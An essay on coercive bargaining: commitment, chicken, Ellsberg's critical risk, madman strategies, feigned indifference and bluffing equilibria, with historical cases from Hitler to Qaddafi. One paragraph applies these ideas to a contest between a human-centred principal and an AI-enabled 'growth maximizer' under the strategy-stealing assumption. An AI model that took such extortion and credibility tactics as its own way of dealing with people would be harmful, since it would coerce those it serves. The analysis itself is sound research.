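# Madman Strategies and Feigned Indifference as Sources of Bargaining Power

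## How a threat works, and two ways to change its force

A coercive threat is a statement that one side will cause harm unless the other gives something up. Governments, unions, firms and criminals all make such threats, and economists and political scientists have studied them closely since the 1950s, when most people's main fear was nuclear war. Some of this research examines how a party can gain bargaining power by looking mad enough to do something ruinous, which makes it frightening to refuse, or by seeming not to mind losing the thing under threat, which makes it hard to coerce.

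A threat that would hurt its maker if carried out is worth making only if the other side believes it, and the other side has a good reason not to. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) used a threat of this kind as an example in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A driver who wants to enter a full lane threatens to hit the next car unless it lets him in. The collision would dent his own car too, and he has no reason to cause it before the other driver decides, or afterwards, since it would not win him the place in the lane. If both drivers can see this, the other one has no obvious reason to give way. Some threats don't have this problem. A firm that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does may only be reporting what it would do anyway.

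The driver leaning on the horn is the threatener, and the driver he wants to move is the target. Credibility is the probability the target assigns to the threatener carrying out the threat if the target refuses. The target may be wrong, either believing a bluffer or doubting a threatener who is serious. The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if bargaining breaks down. On the road, each driver gets a dented car if the threatener carries out the threat. In an ordinary house sale, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Assurance is the target's belief that conceding will end the threat.

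A commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own option to back down. Schelling illustrated it with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher won't convince a seller who knows the true figure. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so a seller who has seen the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that the third party will otherwise collect nothing because the sale will go through at $16,000. A commitment therefore has to be both easy to see and hard to undo, and most real ones fall short on one or the other.

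### The game of chicken

The standard model of two people threatening each other with a shared disaster is the game of chicken. Two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The table below shows illustrative payoffs, with A's listed first in each cell and B's second.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

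Each driver's best move depends on what the other does. If A expects B to drive on, A should swerve, and if A expects B to swerve, A should drive on. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither driver would want to change alone. The game has two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice. A gives way in one and B gives way in the other. The payoffs don't determine which one occurs, so the outcome depends on what the drivers believe about each other. In W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, the winner is the driver whose swagger or past reputation persuades the other that she is more willing to risk a crash.

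Even a small chance that B will drive on can be enough to make A swerve. Suppose A thinks that B will drive on with probability q. Swerving is then worth −q to A on average, and driving on is worth 1 − 11q, so A does better to swerve once q is above 0.1. The threshold is this low because a crash is so much worse for A than swerving.

In the game of chicken, a driver can win through commitment. If he speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver realises it, the other has to yield. Schelling described this as leaving the other party the last clear chance to avoid the accident, a phrase he took from the law. The danger is that both drivers do it at once, which is why writers on nuclear crises so often compare them to chicken. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), for instance, models the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a version of the game that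 unfolds over time, with both sides practising brinkmanship.

### The critical risk

In many cases only one side makes a threat, and a simple calculation gives the target's best reply. Let s be the value of the target's position if nothing changes, c its value if the target concedes, and w its value if the threatener carries out the threat. The target would rather keep its current position than concede, and would rather concede than suffer the harm, so s > c > w. Let p be the credibility of the threat.

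A target who concedes gets c for certain. A target who refuses gets w with probability p and keeps s with probability 1 − p, which comes to s − p(s − w) on average. Conceding is better when c is larger than that, and rearranging gives the condition:

p > (s − c) / (s − w)

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the credibility above which the target does better by conceding than by refusing. Its numerator is what the target loses by conceding, and its denominator is what the target loses by refusing if the threat is genuine.

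If s is 100, c is 70 and w is 0, the critical risk is 30/100, or 0.3. At a credibility of 0.2, refusing is worth 80 on average, so the target should refuse. At 0.4, refusing is worth only 60, so the target should give in. A target who thinks the threat is probably a bluff may therefore still do best to give in.

The term comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In March 1959 he gave a series of public lectures in Boston called "The Art of Coercion". Ellsberg (1968), *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, reprints one of them and sets out a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. The lecture opened with a bank robbery from the previous December. A "little old lady" passed a teller a note saying that her glass held acid and that she would throw it in his face, and he handed over $3,420. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science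 of extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman gave numbers to a choice like the teller's. The damage is 0 if he refuses and she does nothing, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he refuses and she acts. The critical risk is then 20/100, so complying is the better choice if the chance that she acts is above one in five. A glass of clear liquid may well be enough to convince a teller that it is. Casselman concedes that nobody can measure real payoffs precisely enough to use the calculation in practice.

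In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had already proposed a related measure of a bargainer's willingness to risk conflict, which is higher when the bargainer has little to lose if talks fail.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) applied the formula to nuclear war. He called his framework "a machine for asking useful questions", and used it to ask how likely an American attack would have to look before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first. Here s is the value of no war, w is the value of being hit, and striking first replaces conceding as the way to escape the risk. American planners should want the critical risk, the level at which the Soviets would strike, to be high, because if it is low, an ambiguous radar signal could set off a war. Ellsberg noticed that the critical risk reaches 1 when striking first would leave the Soviet Union no better off than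 being struck. If striking first would be worse than being struck, Soviet leaders would have no reason to strike even if they were certain of an attack.

Ellsberg returned to this idea after the American failure in Vietnam. The United States had successfully coerced the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, but in 1964 and 1965 it failed to coerce a far weaker North Vietnam. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970) argues that a coercer has to get the target's perceived risk above its critical risk, by raising the first, lowering the second, or both. Soviet leaders could remove missiles from Cuba without endangering their regime, and Americans of all kinds plainly thought the missiles worth a fight. North Vietnam's leaders cared far more about what Washington wanted them to give up, and had more reason to doubt that Washington would carry out its ultimate threats. Their critical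 risk looked much higher and their perceived risk much lower, and the United States could do little about either. This plausibly explains why bombing failed in Vietnam when a private ultimatum had worked over Cuba, but Ellsberg wrote it knowing how both cases had ended, and nobody measured either risk at the time.

The size of the demand matters as much as the size of the harm. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion pays, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and has a button that would destroy all of his $10,000 at a cost to her of $500. Bob's critical risk is 0.1. A companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, varies the demand. At $10, Bob's critical risk is 0.001 and he might well pay, while at $9,000 it is 0.9 because paying is nearly as bad as losing everything.

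Assurance affects c, because a target who expects the threatener to come back next month should count next month's demand as part of the cost of paying today. In the running example, a target who is sure that a second demand for 30 will follow the first should put c at 40, which doubles the critical risk to 0.6. A target who expects a payment to attract other extortionists should also raise c. A threatener may thus have to seem both trustworthy and dangerous, which is hard to do. Schelling suggested dividing a bargain into small steps, so that each side can test the other's good faith without risking much.

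### Seeming mad and seeming not to care

The target concedes when credibility exceeds the critical risk, so there are two quantities to tamper with.

A madman strategy means deliberately appearing irrational, unpredictable or extreme to make costly threats more credible. Ellsberg listed it among the ways of making a threat plausible, and Schelling remarked that a man threatening to stab himself on your porch is more likely to succeed if his eyes are bloodshot. Suppose a sober threatener has a credibility of 0.2. A target with a critical risk of 0.3 refuses. If the same threatener can look unhinged enough to raise that credibility to 0.35, the target hands over 30. The target's stakes are the same in both cases, but the target now thinks the threat is more likely to be carried out.

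Feigned indifference means pretending not to mind a loss that one does mind, and here the pretender is usually the target. Before making a threat, the threatener has to guess the target's critical risk, and especially w. Suppose the target's true w is 0, but the target persuades the threatener that it is 80. The threatener then calculates a critical risk of 30/20, or 1.5. No probability exceeds 1, so the threatener should expect the threat to fail even if the target is certain that the threatener will carry it out. The target would be giving up 30 to avoid losing 20, so the threatener has no reason to make the threat.

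This protection has two limits. The threatener can bring the apparent critical risk down to 0.5 by demanding only 10. The target's true critical risk is also still 0.3, so if the threatener doubts the performance and makes a credible threat anyway, the target faces the same choice as before, with just as much to lose.

Seeming mad and seeming indifferent are easy to confuse. In chicken, for example, each driver is both threatener and target, so if A seems not to mind a crash, B will think A both more likely to drive on and harder to scare. If A's loss from a crash were only 1 instead of 10, the probability of B driving on at which A should swerve would rise from 0.1 to 1, and A would never do better by swerving. In a one-sided threat the two effects are separate, because seeming mad changes what the target expects the threatener to do, while seeming indifferent changes what the threatener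 thinks the target values.

### What a refusal costs the threatener

Whether the threat is worth making depends on what the threatener could gain or lose and how likely the target is to refuse. Suppose the threatener gains 30, the amount the target gives up, if the threat succeeds, and loses 10 by carrying out a refused threat. If the target refuses with probability r, a threatener who always carries out refused threats gets an average of 30(1 − r) − 10r = 30 − 40r. This is positive only when r is below 0.75.

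That wide margin works against anyone who feigns indifference. A threatener who sees a 60 per cent chance that the target is truly indifferent and will refuse, and a 40 per cent chance that the target is pretending and will pay, still gains 6 on average by going ahead. With these numbers, the pretender has to make the threatener more than 75 per cent sure that the indifference is real. The calculation leaves out effects on reputation. Carrying out one threat may make the next more believable, but it may also turn possible partners into enemies.

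A threat is less likely to be profitable if the target can retaliate. Alice gains $1,000 if her threat succeeds and loses $500 if Bob refuses and she presses her button, so the threat is profitable on average if the chance of refusal is below about 67%. *Factors of extortion scenarios* then gives Bob a button of his own, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money at some cost to him. If Bob is certain to retaliate, a refusal costs Alice $2,500, and her threat is profitable on average only if the chance of refusal is below about 29%.

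Writers disagree about whether a threat must hurt the target more than it hurts the threatener. The same essay lists this as a condition for extortion to work well, and its companion argues that Alice's threat would lack credibility if the button destroyed all her own money too. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sets out to disprove the requirement, and Schelling had already observed that a threat to smash an old car with a new one can succeed if the other driver believes it. Arithmetic supports them. Suppose that carrying out the threat would make the threatener lose 150 and the target lose 100. The threat is still worth making if the target refuses less than one time in six. A large loss for the threatener does make a threat harder to believe, but this depends on how the loss compares with what the threatener hopes to win, not with what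 the target would lose.

This applies to a conflict that powerful AI systems might make possible, between a human-centered principal and a growth maximizer. The principal is a person or group whose AI systems serve it faithfully and who values people, places and other things that are easily destroyed. The growth maximizer is an actor that wants only to increase its resources or influence. A threat to ruin a city might put w near 0 for the principal, while the growth maximizer would count only the lost production. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, people can copy any strategy that an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, with similar success for similar resources. If that holds, the principal should be able to bargain as though it cared as little as the growth maximizer does. It would have to make this indifference convincing while its AI systems went on serving someone who cares a great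 deal.

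## Why appearing irrational can make a threat believable

The idea of gaining an advantage by feigning madness is much older than nuclear strategy. The political scientist Roseanne McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) begins its history of the idea with Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote in 1517 that "at times it is a very wise thing to simulate madness". His example was Lucius Junius Brutus, who played the fool so that the last king of Rome would not think him dangerous, and later helped to overthrow the king. The strategists who took up the idea in the 1950s were instead interested in madness that frightens people, because nuclear weapons had given governments threats that no sensible leader would carry out.

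### Rationality as a handicap

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that many attributes of a rational person are "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts. A rational person in this sense has consistent values, takes in information, calculates correctly and controls what he does, and he can lack any one of these attributes while keeping the rest. Schelling suggested that someone facing extortion might protect himself by drugging his brain, getting his assets legally impounded, or breaking the hand he signs cheques with. The extortionist would then have little reason to make a threat, because the victim could not comply. The secret ballot protects voters in a similar way, because a voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot show anyone who threatens him that he complied.

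Strategists came to call this the rationality of irrationality. A person who thinks calmly about a conflict may conclude that he would do better if he were less able to reason, or if others believed he was. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seemed to understand this, deliberately or by instinct. A patient who threatens to cut a vein unless he gets his way, and who seems not to care about the injury, is hard to discipline and good at coercing the staff. The man with bloodshot eyes on the porch coerces people in the same way.

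Schelling took the point further in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) gathers some of the main passages. One uses a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies nitroglycerin to anarchists. He walks freely past the London police because he carries enough of it to kill anyone who seizes him, and he keeps one hand on the trigger. A companion asks why the police should believe that he would blow himself up. The chemist answers that he is safe because the police believe he would use the explosive, and that merely having it would not protect him.

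Schelling was less sure that governments could behave like this for long. He repeated a story in which Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent in tanks, and Khrushchev's colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Pierre Gallois, a French general, admired the outburst as shrewd. Schelling thought that a country spending 50 billion dollars a year on defence should be able to buy something less idiosyncratic, and that a government that had to look responsible could hardly keep seeming impetuous forever.

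The best-known illustration of the tactic comes from Herman Kahn, formerly of the RAND Corporation. In *On Escalation* (1965), he described a driver who arrives drunk for a game of chicken, throws whisky bottles out of the car and wears very dark glasses. Once the car is moving fast, he throws the steering wheel out of the window. Kahn added that the driver has a problem if his opponent isn't watching or uses the same tactic.

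### Ellsberg's two forms of useful madness

In his lecture on blackmail on 10 March 1959, Ellsberg listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably to carrying it out. He can put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. He can make the victim unsure what would be rational, for example by hiding how badly he expects a war to go. Or he can appear irrational or actually be so, which was how Ellsberg saw Hitler.

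The Daily Beast's *The GOP Masters of the Credible Threat* points out that the more a blackmailer would forfeit by backing down, the more believable he becomes, but the more danger he is in if the victim holds out. Appearing irrational requires no visible stake, which makes it easy to try but also easy to doubt.

Ellsberg gave a separate lecture on the subject, "The Political Uses of Madness", on 26 March. McManus calls it the first and most complete statement of the madman theory. Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who threatens another state with war unless it meets a demand, and he described two forms of apparent madness that would make the threat more believable.

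One form of apparent irrationality is unpredictability. The target comes to think, in Ellsberg's words, that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything". That can be enough when the threat is nuclear war. Suppose the target would lose 50 by conceding and 10,000 in a war. Its critical risk, the chance of war above which it should concede, is then 0.5 per cent, so a 1 per cent chance is enough to make it give in. If the blackmailer asks for something worth 500, the critical risk rises to 5 per cent and the target should refuse. Unpredictability therefore works best for extracting small concessions with enormous threats.

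The other form is an abnormal set of payoffs. The blackmailer is consistent and even predictable, but he wants or expects things that his opponent would not have guessed. Examples are indifference to the costs of war and a refusal to settle for anything short of total victory. Consistent goals can be called extreme preferences when they are so unusual that they make acts most people would consider ruinous look worthwhile. A leader who has them may carry out a threat simply because he prefers to, and an opponent who knows this can be nearly certain of what will follow a refusal.

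Ellsberg's main example was Hitler. Ellsberg thought Hitler relied on seeming unpredictable when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and on seeming to have abnormal goals when he demanded part of Czechoslovakia in 1938.

According to History News Network, Ellsberg also lectured on blackmail and madness to Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard. Kissinger later served Richard Nixon, who had his own madman theory, but Ellsberg doubted that the lectures and Nixon's theory were connected. In his 2017 memoirs, he wrote that he had never expected the approach to appeal to an American leader or thought it remotely advisable. He told McManus in an email that he had meant to warn Americans about how their adversaries might behave, which fits his choice of Hitler as the main example. But a good description of blackmail is also useful to blackmailers, and Casselman remarks that Schelling and Ellsberg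 together worked out a clear policy for blackmailing more successfully.

### Commitment, bluff and chance

People often use the word "mad" for tactics that don't depend on madness. Kahn's driver combines two tactics. The whisky and the dark glasses suggest that he can't judge the danger, while throwing away the steering wheel means that he can't swerve even if he judges it perfectly. Throwing away the wheel is a commitment, and a sober driver could make it just as well. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, made a commitment when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island that his Communist enemies threatened. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling explained that evacuating the troops under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they would have had to fight. The Communists could see this whether or not they thought Chiang was rational.

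A bluff is a threat that its maker does not intend to carry out. A leader who feigns madness is deceiving others about his character, and he may or may not also be bluffing, since sane people often bluff and a madman may be sincere. In November 1958, Khrushchev threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western military access to West Berlin within six months. Harriman met him the following July and, as McManus reports, thought the performance "all bluff". He also warned that Khrushchev was impetuous and might overplay his hand. Harriman was thus fairly confident that Khrushchev did not intend to carry out the threat, but less confident that someone with his temper would stick to that intention.

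Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener raises the risk of a disaster that neither side would choose. The Western garrison in Berlin, for example, included about 7,000 American soldiers, who could not have stopped the Soviet army but would have fought and died if it attacked. The fighting might have grown into a war that neither government wanted. Soviet leaders could fear this even if they thought President Eisenhower was entirely sane.

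The political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that chance and choice are harder to separate than this. In the standard account, leaders have to lose control of events, because no rational leader would choose mutual destruction. They reply that a leader who fully controls his weapons might still choose it, out of emotion or psychological bias. If they are right, opponents have some reason to fear any leader with nuclear weapons, and acting mad adds less to that fear than supporters of the madman theory suppose.

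### The argument and its weak points

The case for a madman strategy rests on five premises:

1. Carrying out the threat would cost the threatener more than it gained him, so a target who thinks him sane, with ordinary goals, gives the threat little credibility.
2. The threatener can make the target believe that he is unpredictable or has extreme preferences.
3. This belief raises the credibility of the threat above the target's critical risk.
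4. The target understands the threat, compares the outcomes and acts on the comparison.
5. The target expects that conceding will end the danger.

If all five hold, the target concedes.

People usually believe a country's threat to defend its homeland, even if the country seems rational and carrying out the threat would be terrible for it. Schelling observed that nobody supposed Churchill had stayed up all night checking the calculations before he said that the British would fight on the beaches. Threats made on behalf of other countries are harder to believe, and Schelling had met Frenchmen who doubted that the United States would fire missiles at Russia to defend France. A reputation for madness helps most in cases like this, where the threatener seems to have little at stake compared with the harm it would suffer by acting.

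Feigning madness convincingly is difficult because the target knows why a sane leader might want to look mad. American officials had worried about Khrushchev's temper in 1956 and 1957. But by March 1959, a State Department report described his mood swings as strategic, and Nixon, then vice president, came back from Moscow that summer with the same impression. McManus also cites political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Khrushchev, Nixon as president, and North Korea's leaders all failed to persuade their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats.

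Even a convincing show of unpredictability may not help. Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017) reports that the economist Sandeep Baliga rejects the view that volatility is an asset. An unpredictable leader might also fail to act on a threat. If opponents think a steady leader is 90 per cent likely to carry out a threat, he can only lose by becoming erratic. Unpredictability helps only a leader whose threats opponents would otherwise doubt, and only if they expect his erratic behaviour to be violent. McManus notes that leaders could in theory be irrationally peaceful, though hardly anyone would call such leaders madmen.

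A threat also works only if its target is sane enough to respond. Schelling wrote that threats often fail to control madmen, just as they fail to control small children. His favourite example was Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, who was in a dispute with Britain over oil in the early 1950s. Mossadegh received visitors in pyjamas and reportedly wept, and Western diplomats could not tell whether he understood their warnings about what would happen to his country. Schelling compared the problem to threatening a new puppy. Mossadegh may have understood the warnings but cared more about Iranian oil than the diplomats expected. In either case, being hard to threaten did not protect him from the coup that Britain and the United States backed in August 1953, which removed him from office.

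### Why conceding to a madman may not help

The most serious objection is that a madman has trouble convincing people they will be safe if they comply. Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" can only deter someone who also hears an implied promise that stopping will keep him safe. The qualities that make a madman's threat believable may also lead people to expect an attack even if they give in.

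Keeping the promise also requires a sacrifice. *Credible Commitments* points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. Once the target has conceded, the threatener has to give up whatever he could still gain by attacking. For most leaders this is little, because war brings heavy losses. A leader who thinks war would bring him no losses and who always wants more has much more to give up, so his promise is the least believable.

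The critical risk, as usually calculated, leaves this out by assuming that a target who concedes is safe. Let a be the probability that the threatener will do the harm even after a concession. As before, the target values no change at s, conceding at c and the harm at w, and p is the credibility of the threat. Conceding is now worth c − a(c − w), and the target does better to concede only when:

p > (s − c) / (s − w) + a(c − w) / (s − w)

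The first fraction is the critical risk. The second term is the extra credibility the threat needs because the target distrusts the threatener. With s at 100, c at 70 and w at 0, the condition becomes p > 0.3 + 0.7a.

Suppose a sober threatener has a credibility of 0.2. The target is sure that he won't attack if it concedes, but it refuses. He then behaves wildly enough to raise his credibility to 0.5. If the target still trusts him, it now concedes. But if his behaviour makes the target think there is a 0.3 chance that he will attack even if it concedes, he needs a credibility of 0.51 to win a concession, so the target still refuses. If an attack is just as likely after a concession as after a refusal, no credibility is high enough, because the target gains nothing by conceding.

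Expecting further demands also raises the critical risk. A second demand for 30 doubled it, a third would raise it to 0.9, and a fourth would bring the total demanded to 120, more than the threatened harm. A target that expects four demands should therefore refuse even if it is certain that the threatener will act.

The target may also be able to attack first. In the example where the madman has a credibility of 0.5 and might attack anyway, refusing is worth 50 to the target and conceding is worth 49. If a preventive war were worth 55, the target would attack. Against the sober threatener, refusing was worth 80, so the target would not have attacked. Schelling saw a similar danger in nuclear strategy, where a country too capable of surprise attack might frighten its enemy into striking first.

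McManus describes two pieces of research suggesting that a target may refuse to concede if it doubts that conceding will make it safe. She and Andrew Kydd built a formal model in which a state can still attack after its demands are met. In this model, a lower cost of war can make peaceful coercion harder, because the target fears that a concession will weaken it in the next conflict. The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that states seldom compromise with a leader they consider unusually aggressive by nature, because they don't expect to be secure until that leader is gone. Some targets will still concede to buy time while they prepare to fight.

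### Madness about one thing

McManus answers the objection by arguing that a leader's madness need not extend to everything. She sorts apparent madness by how opponents expect a leader to make decisions, rather than by psychiatric diagnosis. Opponents may think that he weighs consequences but has extreme preferences, or that he sometimes fails to weigh consequences at all, usually because he is angry. Either kind of madness may be situational, meaning limited to particular issues or provocations, or dispositional, meaning present in everything he does. The table shows the effect she expects from each combination and the case she uses to illustrate it.

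| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59 |
| **Dispositional** | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration | Harmful: Muammar al-Qaddafi against the Reagan administration |

She expects extreme preferences on a single issue to help most. Opponents who think a leader will accept any loss for one province can be almost sure that he will fight for it (p is close to 1 in the formula) and can hope that he will be satisfied once he has it (a is close to 0).

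A leader who is merely hot-tempered is also fairly safe to appease, since he won't attack without a reason. But nobody knows whether a given provocation will make him lose his temper. Suppose opponents put the chance of war if they resist at 0.95 for the obsessive leader and 0.3 for the hot-tempered one. A target with a critical risk of 0.5 would give in only to the obsessive leader, while a target with a critical risk of 0.2 would give in to both.

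The reply weakens the objection, but it also removes much of the irrationality from the madman theory. A leader who cares intensely about one issue and calculates sensibly is rational by the usual standards of game theory, as McManus acknowledges, and many people would just call him determined. The target also still has to believe that the obsession stops where the leader says it does, and the leader has every reason to promise this whether or not it is true.

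### Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam and Qaddafi

Hitler made this promise in 1938, when he demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. In September, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". Yet after meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. Hitler's values struck British officials as strange. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, thought them so abnormal that argument seemed useless. Chamberlain was certain that refusing Hitler's demand would mean war.

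Hitler also told Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe. Chamberlain repeatedly assured his colleagues that Hitler wanted only to unite the Germans, and Britain and France gave way. Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win his colleagues over, but McManus replies that he would not have needed to unless they cared whether Hitler's aims were that limited. Later events also fit her account. In March 1939, German troops occupied Prague, which a desire to unite Germans could not explain, and within weeks Britain promised to support Poland. Britain had other reasons to concede in 1938, including its fear of German military power, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much Hitler's apparent obsession added.

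Western officials thought that Khrushchev had more ordinary goals, but they worried about his temper. Patrick Reilly, the British ambassador in Moscow, described him as a normal human being with a normal family life who had lost a son in the Second World War. But John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had said in 1956 that Khrushchev was obviously drunk much of the time and capable of acting without calculating the consequences. British officials who visited Moscow in March 1959 found him remarkably emotional, and their government wanted to accommodate him by recognising East Germany and negotiating new rules of access to Berlin. Eisenhower thought that backing down would gravely damage America's reputation. Khrushchev disavowed his ultimatum that September.

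McManus takes the split between the allies to show that a feared temper can sway a less determined opponent but fail against a more determined one. However, American officials also generally thought war less likely than the British did, and some had decided that Khrushchev was putting on an act. Washington may therefore have stood firm because it cared more about Berlin, because it believed the threat less, or both, and the case doesn't show which.

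McManus uses the confrontation with Saddam Hussein as an example of extreme preferences that seemed to have no limit. In November 2002, British defence intelligence called him a "judicious political calculator" who was by no means irrational, but also a risk-taker with a distorted sense of what he stood to gain and lose. Bush called him a madman and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box". American officials who believed that he would always want more power saw little point in trying to deter him, and readmitting weapons inspectors in late 2002 did not save him from invasion. Bill Clinton's administration had thought that it could contain him. A leader's reputation for madness thus depends partly on who is judging him, which limits how well he can control it.

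Several of the American statements about Saddam come from memoirs by people who had helped start the war and had an interest in describing him as impossible to deter. The intelligence reports from before the invasion are better evidence, though they too came from governments that were already considering an attack.

Reagan called Qaddafi the "mad dog of the Middle East" and thought him irrational as well as barbaric. There were rumours in intelligence circles that a venereal disease caused his behaviour. McManus concedes that Qaddafi is not a pure case, because the CIA also credited him with a consistent aim, a single Arab state at the core of a larger Islamic one. After the bombing of a Berlin discotheque in 1986, American aircraft struck Libya, and their targets included the compound where Qaddafi lived. The White House had prepared a statement that would have called his death "a fortunate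 by-product" of self-defence. The strike looks more like an attempt to get rid of him than to bargain with him. He survived, and in the early 2000s he renounced terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, so he may have been easier to influence than Reagan's officials believed.

McManus presents the four cases as a test of whether her theory is plausible. They show officials asking whether a leader's ambitions had limits, and leaning towards compromise or war depending on the answer. They can't show how often this happens or how large the effect is. She chose the leaders from her own knowledge of history, so she knew how each crisis had ended. All four were dictators. The two whose madness seemed limited also had powerful armed forces, while the two whose madness seemed general were far weaker than the United States, so military strength would explain the outcomes equally well.

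She answers that the fear of Saddam growing stronger was itself a reason to attack him early, and that Washington would have put up with more from either man if it had thought him sane. This explains why American leaders wanted to act but not why they felt able to, and they would probably have been more careful with a nuclear power.

Another reason Saddam and Qaddafi are awkward cases for the madman theory is that they mostly acted first, by expelling inspectors or sponsoring attacks, and then tried to deter a response. The theory is about someone who demands a concession and threatens harm. McManus replies that acting first should have helped them, because it left the United States to decide whether to start a war.

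She also compares only the effects of each reputation, not how hard it is to create. A leader can stage a tantrum in an afternoon, but a reputation for being obsessed with one issue probably takes years of consistent behaviour to establish. Hitler's party had made the union of all Germans the first point of its programme in 1920, and he may well have been as willing to fight for the Sudetenland as he seemed. By contrast, American officials suspected Khrushchev of putting on an act, and the status of West Berlin did not change.

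## When a sane bargainer can pass for an unreasonable one

Game theorists have studied how people who mean their threats affect the prospects of people who are bluffing. Hitler may have meant his threats over the Sudetenland, while Khrushchev was probably bluffing over Berlin. The models contain an unreasonable type, who holds to a demand or carries out a threat whatever the consequences, and a reasonable player, who would rather back down than suffer a disaster. Opponents can't tell which type they face, but they know roughly how common each is. A reasonable player may then benefit from acting like the unreasonable type.

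The idea dates from 1982, when David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, applied it to a puzzle about a man who owns shops in 20 towns. A possible competitor appears in one town after another, and a price war would cost the owner more than sharing the market. In the last town he has nobody left to frighten, so he shares. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would frighten nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. He should therefore never fight, which seems wrong as a prediction about real monopolists. The four economists showed that the reasoning fails if competitors see even a small chance that he likes fighting. He then has a reason to fight early on even if he dislikes it, because fighting keeps them unsure. Myerson (2009) argued in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that game theorists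 learned to analyse such problems, in which players have different information, only after Schelling had shown why they needed to.

### How often a bluffer can afford to bluff

An example with a single threat shows how imitation works. Suppose that 5 per cent of potential threateners are mad, meaning that they always make the threat and always carry it out if the target refuses. The other 95 per cent are sane and would never carry it out, but they can make the same threat as a bluff. As before, the target would lose 30 by conceding and 100 if the threat were carried out, so its critical risk is 0.3. A sane threatener gains 30 if the target concedes and loses 10, in embarrassment and lost standing, if the target refuses.

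A situation in which every sane threatener bluffs can't last, and neither can one in which none does. If they all bluff, the target learns nothing from a threat about who is making it. The threat's credibility is only 5 per cent, so the target refuses and each bluffer loses 10. If none of them bluffs, anyone who makes the threat must be mad, so the target always concedes and a sane threatener would gain 30 by bluffing.

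In equilibrium, sane threateners bluff some of the time. Let m be the probability that a sane threatener bluffs. The credibility of a threat is the share of threats that come from the mad, and it has to equal the target's critical risk:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95m) = 0.3

This gives m = 0.035/0.285, or about 12 per cent. Of every 1,000 potential threateners, the 50 who are mad and about 117 of the 950 who are sane make the threat, so about 30 per cent of those who make it are mad. If sane threateners bluffed less often than this, the target would always concede, so they would all want to bluff. If they bluffed more often, the target would always refuse, so none of them would want to bluff.

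The target must also concede often enough to leave a sane threatener indifferent between bluffing and keeping quiet. If the target concedes with probability y, a bluff is worth 30y − 10(1 − y) on average. This is zero when y is 0.25, so the target concedes a quarter of the time.

Sane threateners thus gain nothing on average, because their failed bluffs cancel out their successes. Their imitation still hurts the target, which faces a threat in one encounter out of six and loses an average of 30 per threat whether it concedes or refuses. It therefore loses 5 per encounter, compared with 1.5 if only the mad made threats. The mad also do worse, since without imitators they would win a concession every time.

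Sane threateners would do better if they could agree to bluff slightly less. If they bluffed 11 per cent of the time instead of 12, credibility would rise to 0.32, the target would always concede, and each sane threatener would gain 3.3 on average. But each could then gain 30 by bluffing every time, so the agreement would collapse.

Imitation therefore works only while imitators are rare and some people really are the type being imitated. If no potential threateners were mad, the target would ignore every threat. If only 1 per cent were mad, sane ones could bluff only about 2 per cent of the time. If more than 30 per cent were mad, every sane threatener could bluff and the target would still always concede. Pretending not to mind a loss likewise works only if some people truly don't mind it.

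A sane threatener who imitates a mad one has to copy his demand as well as his manner. A demand for 4 instead of 30 has a critical risk of only 0.04, so the target should concede even if every sane threatener makes that demand. But if all the mad threateners ask for 30, someone who asks for 4 shows that he is sane.

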